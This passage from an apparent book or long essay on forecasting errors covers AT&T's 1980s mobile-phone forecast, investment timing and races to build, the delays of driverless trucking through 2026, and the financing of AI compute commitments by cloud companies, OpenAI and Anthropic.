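Mobile phones are the best-known case of a forecast that was much too low. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many. In this account, AT&T decided that mobile phones had little future and later had to buy its way into the market.

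Other accounts differ. The newsletter So What? describes a forecast for the whole world. *McCaw/AT&T History*, from Rutgers University's WINLAB, does not mention McKinsey. It describes an AT&T projection, filed with the Federal Communications Commission, that Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, discovered in 1981. The filing is the earliest document that any of these accounts refers to. McKinsey may have supplied AT&T's figure, which would make both stories true, but that is a guess. The newsletter compares the forecast with the 900,000 people who were joining every three days in 1999, so its version probably dates from around then.

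The forecast also probably doesn't explain what AT&T did. After making the forecast, AT&T built the first American cellular systems, in Chicago and Washington. A court settlement broke up the company in 1984, and its local telephone companies took the cellular business with them. McCaw was delighted by the same figure, because 900,000 subscribers was an enormous market for a company with $5 million in annual revenue. He used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend against cellular licences, which then cost about $4.50 for each person living in the area covered.

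By 1989 McCaw was paying $350 per resident for licences in New York and other large cities, almost 80 times the earlier price. AT&T agreed to buy a third of his company for $3.8 billion in 1992, and a year later announced an $11.5 billion merger with it. These sums, the usual measure of what the low forecast cost AT&T, overstate the loss because AT&T also got a working business with two million customers, and might have had to give up its licences in 1984 even if it had expected them to be valuable.

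Other companies made the same error. In 1980, Motorola projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000, a figure that Time reprinted. In 1993, industry watchers joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were just as far off, according to *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), an article in the trade publication RCR Wireless.

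Demand had been evident for decades. American Heritage's *Cell phone revolution* recounts that the first car phones had waiting lists wherever telephone companies offered them, so the number of users reflected the system's capacity rather than demand. Price also misled people. In 1984 a car phone cost $2,500 and a portable one $4,000 (Leinster, *Mobile phones*, *Fortune*, 1984). A forecast of under a million users might have been about right if phones had stayed that expensive.

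### What a year's delay is worth

A company that doubts a forecast can wait for better evidence, though the price of entry can rise quickly, as it did with McCaw's licences. For example, the owner of the $1 billion network from the first section might think 50% and 20% growth equally likely. If it builds today, the earnings are worth $2,654 million at 50% growth and $694 million at 20%, or $1,674 million on average. After paying for the network, it expects to gain $674 million.

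If the company instead waits a year, it learns which path the market is on and builds only if growth is 50%. The market has grown in the meantime, so the network earns $75 million in its first year instead of $50 million, and its ten years of earnings are worth $3,981 million when it opens. Subtracting the cost of building leaves $2,981 million, or $2,710 million discounted back one year. The company has an even chance of getting this and otherwise builds nothing, so waiting is worth half that, $1,355 million, which is twice as much as building now.

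Most of that gain comes from the delay itself rather than from what the company learns. A company that waited a year and then built regardless would expect $1,279 million. Its network would miss a first year of almost no earnings and gain an eleventh year, which brings in $2.9 billion on the fast path. This depends on growth lasting that long. If the technology became obsolete after year ten whenever the company built, waiting would be worth about $850 million. That is still more than $674 million, mainly because the company avoids owning a network in a slow market.

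Waiting also helps only if investors learn something in the meantime. Internet traffic was so poorly measured that the people financing fibre networks could have waited three years and still believed the wrong growth rate. In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, companies can find out how large a market is only when someone builds, so if they all wait for one another, they learn nothing.

### The race to build first

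The advantage of waiting disappears if a rival takes half the market during the year. The company's half of the fast-growing market would be worth $1,991 million when its network opened. Waiting would then be worth only $450 million, so building now, which is worth $674 million, looks better. The company should wait only if it expects to keep more than about 62% of the market.

This reasoning assumes that building early keeps the rival out. If the rival could arrive a year later and still take half of a fast-growing market, the early builder would expect to gain just $22 million, and would do better to wait as well. So a company has most reason to hurry where latecomers would struggle to win over its early customers, for example because they sign long contracts, or where essentials such as radio licences or land are scarce.

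Each company usually has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a company that builds alone keeps the whole market, and two companies that build at the same time split it equally. The table shows the first company's expected gain.

| | Rival builds now | Rival waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company builds now | −$163 million | $674 million |
| Company waits | 0 | $450 million |

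The company should build if its rival is going to wait, and stay out if its rival is going to build. When it isn't sure, it should build if the chance that the rival builds now is below about 58%. Two companies that each put that chance at 50% will therefore both build, and each will lose $163 million on average, even though neither has misjudged demand and both know that they might lose. Both would have expected $450 million if they had waited.

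The shipowners who anticipated only half of their rivals' response would fall into this trap even more easily, because a company that underestimates the chance of a rival building is more likely to put that chance below the 58% limit. A company can also try to push its rival over the limit by announcing its plans early and signing contracts it can't cancel. A rival that believes the company will build should then stay out, so a commitment that would otherwise look reckless may be worth making. The danger is that the rival is doing the same. The two companies could avoid the loss by agreeing to wait, but competition law generally forbids such agreements, as it did in the bowling industry.

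## Driverless trucks, 2015 to 2026

American trucks move more than 30 million tons of goods a day, and trucking companies struggle to hire drivers, so a driverless truck would probably have found customers quickly. From 2016 to 2021 investors put billions of dollars into companies that expected to have one in service within a few years. Most of those companies closed or gave up on trucks. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that survived, began hauling freight with nobody at the wheel in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat, and it did not run without one again until July 2026.

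### Why highways looked easy

In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) explains that driverless trucking seemed like a well-defined task because a long-haul truck mostly follows a known route down a highway. Highways have few pedestrians or traffic lights, and all the traffic on one side moves in the same direction.

The savings also looked large. US law requires truck drivers to rest for ten hours after 11 hours of driving. At 60 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes 16.7 hours of driving, or 26.7 hours with the rest, so a driverless truck would take 37% less time. On a 2,000-mile trip, it would take 47% less. Aurora (2025) told investors that self-driving trucks could halve transit times, which is about right for the longest routes. Without rest stops, a truck can also cover far more miles a year, so its owner can spread the purchase price over more deliveries.

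### What the companies promised

Former Google engineers founded Otto in January 2016, and Uber bought it that August in a share deal the press valued at $680 million. In October an Otto truck carried a load of beer 120 miles across Colorado with a police escort, while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. Uber closed its truck programme in July 2018, four months after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

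| Company | What it showed or forecast | Money | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otto and Uber | 120-mile beer delivery, 2016 | $680 million reported purchase price | Uber closed the programme in 2018 |
| Starsky Robotics | nine highway miles with nobody aboard, 2019 | about $20 million raised | closed in early 2020 |
| TuSimple | driverless trucks on sale by 2024 | worth about $8.5 billion at its 2021 listing | left the American market in 2023 |
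| Embark | driverless service in 2024 | worth about $5.2 billion in its 2021 listing | sold for $71 million in 2023 |
| Waymo | driverless freight in Texas within a few years | owned by Google's parent company | stopped work on trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis |
| Aurora | launch in late 2023 | worth about $11 billion in its 2021 listing | launched in May 2025 |

TuSimple, Embark and Aurora all went public in 2021. At its listing, TuSimple was valued at more than 1,300 times its revenue that year, which was about $6 million, so investors were paying almost entirely for a forecast. That revenue came mainly from hauling freight with human drivers aboard, which did not show that customers would pay for a driverless service.

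### Why a demonstration proved little

Suppose highways hold 10,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, such as a ladder in the road or a police officer waving traffic onto the verge, and a truck meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. It would meet a surprise about every 1,000 miles, and it would have an 89% chance of meeting none on a 120-mile trip like Otto's.

After five million test miles, engineers have seen only 39% of the kinds of situation, and a new one still turns up about every 1,650 miles. After 50 million miles they have seen over 99%, and a new one turns up about every 150,000 miles, which is less than a busy driverless truck covers in a year. These numbers are invented, and a good system can handle some situations it has never met, but they illustrate how a company could give a convincing demonstration years before it could safely remove the driver.

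A loaded truck also takes longer to stop than a car. At 65 miles an hour it needs about 525 feet, compared with about 316 feet for a car. The truck covers 525 feet in 5.5 seconds at that speed, so its sensors must detect an obstacle well over 5.5 seconds before the truck would reach it. Its software must also tell a tyre from a plastic bag, because braking hard unnecessarily on a highway is dangerous too. Aurora's newest laser sensor has a range of one kilometre, which gives the truck 34 seconds at highway speed, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Aurora says this is twice the range of the closest competing sensor of the same type.

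Breakdowns are another problem. A faulty driverless taxi can often pull over on a city street, but a stopped truck may block several lanes or hide the road from drivers behind it. American rules require the driver to set out warning devices such as flares or triangles, and a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Paxton counts this among the major obstacles to Aurora's expansion. Bad weather and roadworks also held the trucks back, and in May 2026 Aurora was still preparing a software release to let its driverless trucks operate in heavier rain and in every kind of complex highway construction zone.

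### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel to prove their safety. About 1.09 people were dying per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, that chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate, so the fleet must drive at least ln 20 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

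Aurora (2026) reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about 0.16% of the distance required. A system ten times as deadly as the average human driver would have had a 95% chance of driving those 440,000 miles without killing anyone. Interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a fair comparison between driverless highway trucks and human drivers might require even more miles.

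Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can prove itself on them sooner.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Aurora reports no collisions it attributes to its system. An average human driver would have a 43% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a reported crash of any kind, including those other people caused, so Aurora's record is only mild evidence that the system is safe.

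A larger fleet would gather the evidence faster. Aurora said in May that the trucks it runs for the haulage company Werner were each covering more than 4,000 miles a week, or over 225,000 a year by its own calculation. At that rate, 200 trucks would cover 45 million miles a year. They would drive enough miles for the crash test in two weeks, but the deaths test would take six years. So a company can't prove its trucks are as safe as human drivers until it has put a lot of them on the road.

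Developers argue for the safety of their trucks in other ways. In simulation, they can test the software on thousands of variations of a rare event, such as a car cutting in at different speeds, without putting anyone at risk. They also use closed tracks for situations too dangerous or rare to test on public roads. They then assemble the results into a safety case, a structured set of claims about how the truck behaves on a defined route, each with supporting evidence.

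Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival, measures its progress by the share of these claims and evidence that it considers materially complete. That share rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). A safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and here the company making the truck also decides when the evidence is good enough.

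### Warnings that investors could have read

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the founder of Starsky, published an essay called *The End of Starsky Robotics* in March 2020. He blamed the company's failure largely on machine learning, which had improved more slowly than the industry expected because examples of rare events become harder to find as a system gets better. He also wrote that investors saw little progress in the company's safety work. In April 2021, TuSimple went public at a valuation of $8.5 billion.

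Investors had some reason to discount the essay. Seltz-Axmacher was explaining the failure of his own company, which had raised far less money than its rivals and had relied on remote drivers for the parts of a trip off the highway. But his argument about rare events applied to those rivals too, and Uber had already closed its programme.

Disengagement figures, which track how often a human takes over from the software, were an imperfect way to compare companies. The *New York Times* reported in March 2018 that Uber's test cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo had reported about 5,600. The gap strongly suggested that Uber was far behind, but the two companies were driving on different roads, and a cautious test driver takes over more often.

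Both figures were for cars. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to report disengagements every year, but it did not issue its first permits to test autonomous heavy trucks until August 2026, when Aurora and Kodiak received them (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). So in 2021, investors in truck companies had no comparable public record and relied on what the companies chose to release.

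### How Aurora's dates moved

Aurora's own statements give the fullest record of a slipping deadline.

| Date of statement | What Aurora forecast | Months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | launch in late 2023 | 29 |
| November 2022 | launch by the end of 2024 | 26 |
| November 2023 | launch on schedule | 14 |
| October 2024 | launch in April 2025 | 6 |
| October 2025 | no observer in the cab by the second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
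| May 2026 | the same, in the current quarter | 2 |

Sixteen months passed between the first two statements, but the expected launch came only three months closer. An investor could have noticed this in Aurora's November 2022 announcement without knowing anything about trucks. Aurora (2023) kept the same launch date a year later. A deadline that stops being pushed back is a sign of progress, and Aurora launched only a few months after that date.

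Whether Aurora's November 2022 forecast passes Fye and colleagues' test depends on what counts as a launch. The test allows an error of 30% of the forecast period, which was 26 months. The forecast passes if the launch was in May 2025, about four months late, but fails badly if it was in July 2026, almost 19 months late.

May 2025 is hard to accept as the date when driverless trucking began. A couple of weeks after Aurora's launch that month, Paccar, which makes the Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, asked for an observer in the cab, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora agreed and moved the observer to the driver's seat, but said that its software did all the driving. Aurora still counts these trips as driverless. If driverless means that nobody in the vehicle can take control, most of the 440,000 miles do not qualify.

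The fleet also grew slowly. In October 2024, Aurora planned to start with one driverless truck and add more in phases, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. A year later it was running five and hoped to have ten by the end of 2025, according to TribLive (2025). In February 2026, Aurora set a target of more than 200 by the end of the year (*4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, 2026).

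Slipping dates were a good warning of delay, but they did not predict which companies would fail. TuSimple met its most conspicuous deadline, a run with nobody aboard by the end of 2021, when one of its trucks drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix that December. In April 2022 another of its trucks, with a safety driver aboard, swerved across an interstate and hit a concrete barrier. That October the board dismissed the chief executive during an investigation of the company's dealings with a Chinese-backed start-up.

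The surviving companies differed from the failed ones more clearly in how much money they had than in whether they met their deadlines. A company with enough money to keep working for years past its deadline had a chance of seeing its forecast come true. Aurora's accumulated losses had reached $5.4 billion by March 2026, about 270 times the total Starsky raised.

### The position in 2026

Aurora put its second-generation trucks on the road on 22 July 2026 with no one behind the wheel. The new hardware should last a million miles and cost at least 50% less, according to Lockridge (2026), *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Aurora bought the trucks from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering company Roush to install its equipment. Paccar said that month that it still had no plans to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks.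 Part of Aurora's last year of delay therefore came from Paccar's caution as a supplier, which a forecast about software would have missed.

At the end of July, Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new model. It expected to have 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year. Roush was to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or 83 a month. Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives October as the date for reaching that rate, while FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gives the end of the year. If Roush built at the full rate from the start of October, it would produce about 250 trucks by the end of the year, enough to meet the target. If production instead rose steadily from zero and reached the full rate only at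 the end of December, Roush would produce about 125, and Aurora would finish the year with roughly 150 to 170.

The revenue forecast depends on those trucks being busy. Aurora expects revenue of $14 million to $16 million in 2026. It took in $3 million in the first half and expects $8 million in the fourth quarter, which leaves $3 million to $5 million for the third. According to Quartr's headline on the third-quarter results, revenue grew and losses widened. Aurora also says that 200 trucks would bring in $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. It aims to charge over $2 a mile for a full freight service, according to the Chinese finance site CFi.CN (2026). At about that price, each truck would have to drive about 200,000 paid miles a year.

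Aurora's driverless fleet was far below that in the spring. Its total driverless mileage rose from 370,000 at some point in April to just under 440,000 at the end of June, a pace of at most 420,000 miles a year. Two trucks as busy as Werner's could have covered that distance. The pace understates what Aurora could do, because it was preparing to change fleets and running fewer trucks, but the year-end plan still implies about a hundred times as many driverless miles.

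In April 2026 the haulage company Hirschbach signed a memorandum of understanding with Aurora covering 500 trucks, although some reports call it an order. The two companies expected to turn it into a definitive agreement later in the year, with deliveries from 2027. Hirschbach would own the trucks and pay Aurora a fee for the driving system. Aurora hopes the fee will exceed $0.85 a mile. At that rate, with each truck driving 200,000 miles a year, the deal would bring Aurora about $85 million a year.

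Aurora is aiming for 30,000 trucks and $5 billion of revenue in 2030. The two figures are consistent, since 30,000 trucks each driving 196,000 miles a year at $0.85 a mile would earn $5 billion. Together they would drive about 6 billion miles, a tenth of the market that Aurora expects to be open to it by 2028. But going from 200 trucks to 30,000 in four years means multiplying the fleet by 3.5 every year. In October Aurora expected 2027 revenue to be 150% higher than in late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If that is measured against the $80 million annual rate, 2027 revenue would be about $200 million and would have to grow 25-fold in three years to reach $5 billion.

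Kodiak, founded by Otto co-founder Don Burnette, began by testing on highways, then turned to hauling sand for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. It has run trucks there with empty cabs since December 2024, and 35 Atlas trucks carried its system by the end of June 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Aurora had fewer trucks running without anyone aboard a month later.

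Kodiak now plans to start a driverless service between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026. It has driven more than 3.5 million autonomous miles on that route since 2019 with safety drivers aboard, and in September it still had an observer in the cab. If its safety case keeps advancing at its February-to-August pace of about 1.5 percentage points a month, it will reach 100% in January or February 2027, though it could take longer because the last claims may be the hardest to prove. Volvo's autonomous-truck unit plans to begin driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027.

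### Late, and expensive

The forecasts of 2021 correctly predicted that a truck could drive itself along a highway with an empty cab, but they were too early. Aurora expected this to take about two and a half years, and it took five. The forecast of demand is still untested, because a couple of dozen trucks are too few to show how many haulage companies will buy at the price Aurora needs. The technology came too late for TuSimple and Embark, neither of which lasted long enough to sell a driverless truck.

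A developer has to pay its engineers for every quarter of delay. In late 2024 Aurora expected to use $175 million to $185 million of cash a quarter. At that rate, the ten quarters between the end of 2023 and July 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion. Aurora would have had to spend some of that even if its trucks had arrived on time, but the trucks would have been earning money. In the second quarter of 2026 Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million.

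Aurora covered the gap by issuing shares. Its average share count rose 12% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, so existing shareholders who bought no more owned a smaller part of the company. Aurora then sold another 30 million shares for $215 million. At the end of June it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for about six quarters at the rate it expects to spend. It doesn't expect positive free cash flow until 2028, so it will probably have to sell more shares unless its costs fall sharply in 2027, as it hopes.

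Investors who bought into Aurora's listing in 2021 paid $10 a share. The price was $6.15 in August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AUR Archives*. A 10% annual return would have required nearly $16 by then. Embark's shareholders did much worse, as the software company Applied Intuition bought Embark and its technology for about 1.4% of the listing value. In 2020, Aurora took over Uber's self-driving unit in exchange for shares, and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora.

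Investors who bought Aurora shares in August 2026 paid 38% less per share than buyers in 2021 and could see trucks running with empty cabs. They were still paying for a forecast, because that price valued the company at about $12 billion, roughly 800 times the revenue it expected for the year.

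## Spending on AI computing, 2020 to December 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect their combined capital expenditure to be $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres and chips, up from about $250 billion in 2024. Aurora had lost $5.4 billion on driverless trucks by March 2026, which is less than three days of the four companies' expected spending for that year.

### From more compute to more revenue

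Spending on AI computing depends on several linked forecasts. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, reported that language models got steadily better at predicting text as their size, training data and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) increased. A company could therefore estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it, but it still had to guess what new tasks the model would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them.

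Companies also need compute to serve customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors that future demand would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on its draft prospectus published by KSL. If so, Anthropic can sell only as much as its earlier orders for capacity allow.

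Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company had to arrange computing capacity years before it knew how much revenue the capacity would produce, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it arranged too little, it could lose customers to competitors, and if it arranged too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. Anthropic therefore planned for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expected to beat nine times in ten. Graham's surveys found that finance chiefs' forecast ranges are usually too narrow, so the real chance of falling short may be higher than one in ten. Amodei also spoke before Anthropic signed its two largest cloud contracts, in March and April 2026.

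Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. One reason he gave was that Alphabet could use spare computers for its other products, which Anthropic could do far less. In October 2026 Amazon's Andy Jassy conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but told analysts, "We can fund this plan." *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Jassy's forecast that Amazon's cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue.

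Anthropic ordered too little compute in advance for the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If short-term compute costs, say, 50% more than multi-year compute, ordering the same amount in advance would have saved about $1.7 billion.

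### What the four largest companies are spending

All four companies raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year. The last column measures the rise from the middle of each range.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | 11% |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
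| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion | at most 21% |
| All four | at least $640 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion | at most 14% |

Microsoft forecast $175 billion in July. It cut that figure in October because other companies were late delivering capacity it planned to rent, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and will have to spend about as much in the fourth quarter to meet their forecasts. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four together could spend a trillion dollars.

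Capital expenditure leaves out what the companies have promised to buy later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026, and another $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. The commitments include some electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers. Alphabet's customers had signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue.

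### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy

In late 2025 OpenAI put its infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Outsiders can identify contracts for about half that sum. The newsletter AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion, including upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, puts OpenAI's contracts at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. He estimates that OpenAI will spend $614 billion by 2030 if every project goes to plan (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

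OpenAI's own projections are higher and have been rising. Its projected compute spending to 2030 reportedly rose from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A July presentation to investors gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These projections include plans that OpenAI can still change. Its shares are not publicly traded, so it has not had to publish the terms on which it could cancel its contracts.

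Anthropic had to publish its terms because it was selling shares to the public. The September draft that Reuters saw listed at least $518 billion of spending with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, including leases and contracts signed after September. A version filed on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions that the parties still had to meet, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That left about 76% firm, close to the share in the draft. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

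The largest contracts differ a great deal in how easily Anthropic could leave them.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
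| Broadcom (leased chips) | about $161 billion in the September draft | several years | only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | to 2029 | mostly on 90 days' notice |

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. The SpaceX contract is much less binding than its size suggests. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus recorded an early version at $1.25 billion a month, so ending it with 90 days' notice would have cost Anthropic less than $4 billion.

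Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its payments from October 2027 through 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The finance chiefs in Graham's study trusted their own plans for only two years, but half of what Anthropic owes is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is 15% of what it owes its suppliers in the first year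 alone. It has been offering discounts on multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift some of its risk to customers.

### Where the money comes from

Until 2026 the largest technology companies funded most of this spending from their own profits. 虎嗅网's *互联网与AI热潮* (June 2026) treats this as the most basic difference from the dot-com boom, when internet companies depended on venture capital and new shareholders. The difference has since shrunk. The four companies' free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

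The 12-month total was $151 billion in June. It fell by $88 billion, to $63 billion, when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025, and a similar fall next quarter would take it below zero. Some of the fall was temporary, because Alphabet's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter included $5.2 billion for a European fine.

The companies have turned to outside investors for the rest. In June Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, and it has also issued 100-year bonds. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale in October, according to Radar Digital.

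Firms also use outside investors' money by leasing data centres. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and outside investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will rent them from their owners, starting in 2028 and 2029. Its capital expenditure alone therefore understates how much it is committing to AI.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment firms rather than banks, paid for some of Anthropic's chips. In June the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That company now has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of it.

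### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Many of the suppliers also finance the AI companies that buy from them, as Lucent and Nortel did with telephone companies in the 1990s. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion, including $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon's investment equals 36% of its $138 billion contract with OpenAI.

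The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion. Broadcom may provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, and they buy its models and sell competing ones.

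These investments are safer than Lucent's loans in one respect: a customer that sells shares to its supplier has no loan to repay, so a bad year need not bankrupt it. The supplier can also gain a great deal if the shares rise. Anthropic also has paying customers, while many of the new telephone companies had few. But as in the 1990s, orders are a poorer measure of demand when the supplier may have provided part of the money for them.

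By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic signed about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of compute contracts it tracks. Their contracts with Amazon are worth $248 billion, or about 43% of the roughly $578 billion of future revenue that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. An analyst who treats large order books at several cloud companies as separate evidence of demand may be relying mostly on the same two customers' forecasts. Investors made a similar mistake when they treated several reports of the 100-day claim about internet traffic as independent evidence.

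### Who would bear the loss

If demand for AI disappoints, most of Anthropic's business customers can use less. Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, because the company would still owe its minimum payments. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit, and it raised another $81.3 billion in November. That is enough to pay its commitments for more than two years if it had no revenue and no other costs.

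If Anthropic or OpenAI could not pay, the cloud companies would lose the promised revenue. They would still own the data centres and could rent them to others, though probably for less, because an AI company would be most likely to fail when compute was plentiful. Amazon, for example, would lose a customer and the value of its shares in that customer, and would get a lower price for its remaining capacity.

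Moerdler thinks the large cloud companies face little risk from these contracts in the near term. He worries more about specialised suppliers that borrow at high interest rates to buy chips and rent them out. They need constant demand for those chips to repay their loans, and they have no advertising or software profits to cover a shortfall.

Losses could also spread through Anthropic's leased chips. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent and the chips sold for 35% of the $35 billion debt, the sale would raise about $12 billion. American companies recover an average of 35% on their physical assets. If the guaranteed lenders were paid first, Broadcom would have to pay them the remaining $17 billion, and the lenders without a guarantee would lose their entire $6 billion. Used AI chips might sell for less, because other owners would probably be selling at the same time.

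Alphabet has taken on a similar risk. It has provided $98.5 billion in guarantees and other backing for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and it would have to pay if their tenants did not. This would be most likely to happen when demand for Alphabet's own data centres was weak.

Non-cancellable contracts can still fail, as they did for the reactors in Washington State. A court ruled that utilities there had lacked the legal power to sign for plants 4 and 5, and the Supply System defaulted on its bonds. Anthropic clearly has the legal power to sign its contracts, so a court is much less likely to cancel them. But it can't pay money it doesn't have, and it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

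### Electricity for data centres

Utilities also have to rely on other companies' forecasts when they decide how much to build. New grid lines take years longer to build than data centres, so a utility often has to start before it knows whether the customer will come.

Requests for power are a poor guide to what developers will build, because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project and choose the one that can connect it soonest. If a company planning one 500-megawatt data centre applies to four utilities, and each includes it in its forecast, together they will plan for 2,000 megawatts. The traffic takers of 1845 made the same error when they counted the same coach passengers for several railways. A utility can assume that only some requests will go ahead, such as a quarter, but it has little evidence for the right fraction while the business is growing this fast.

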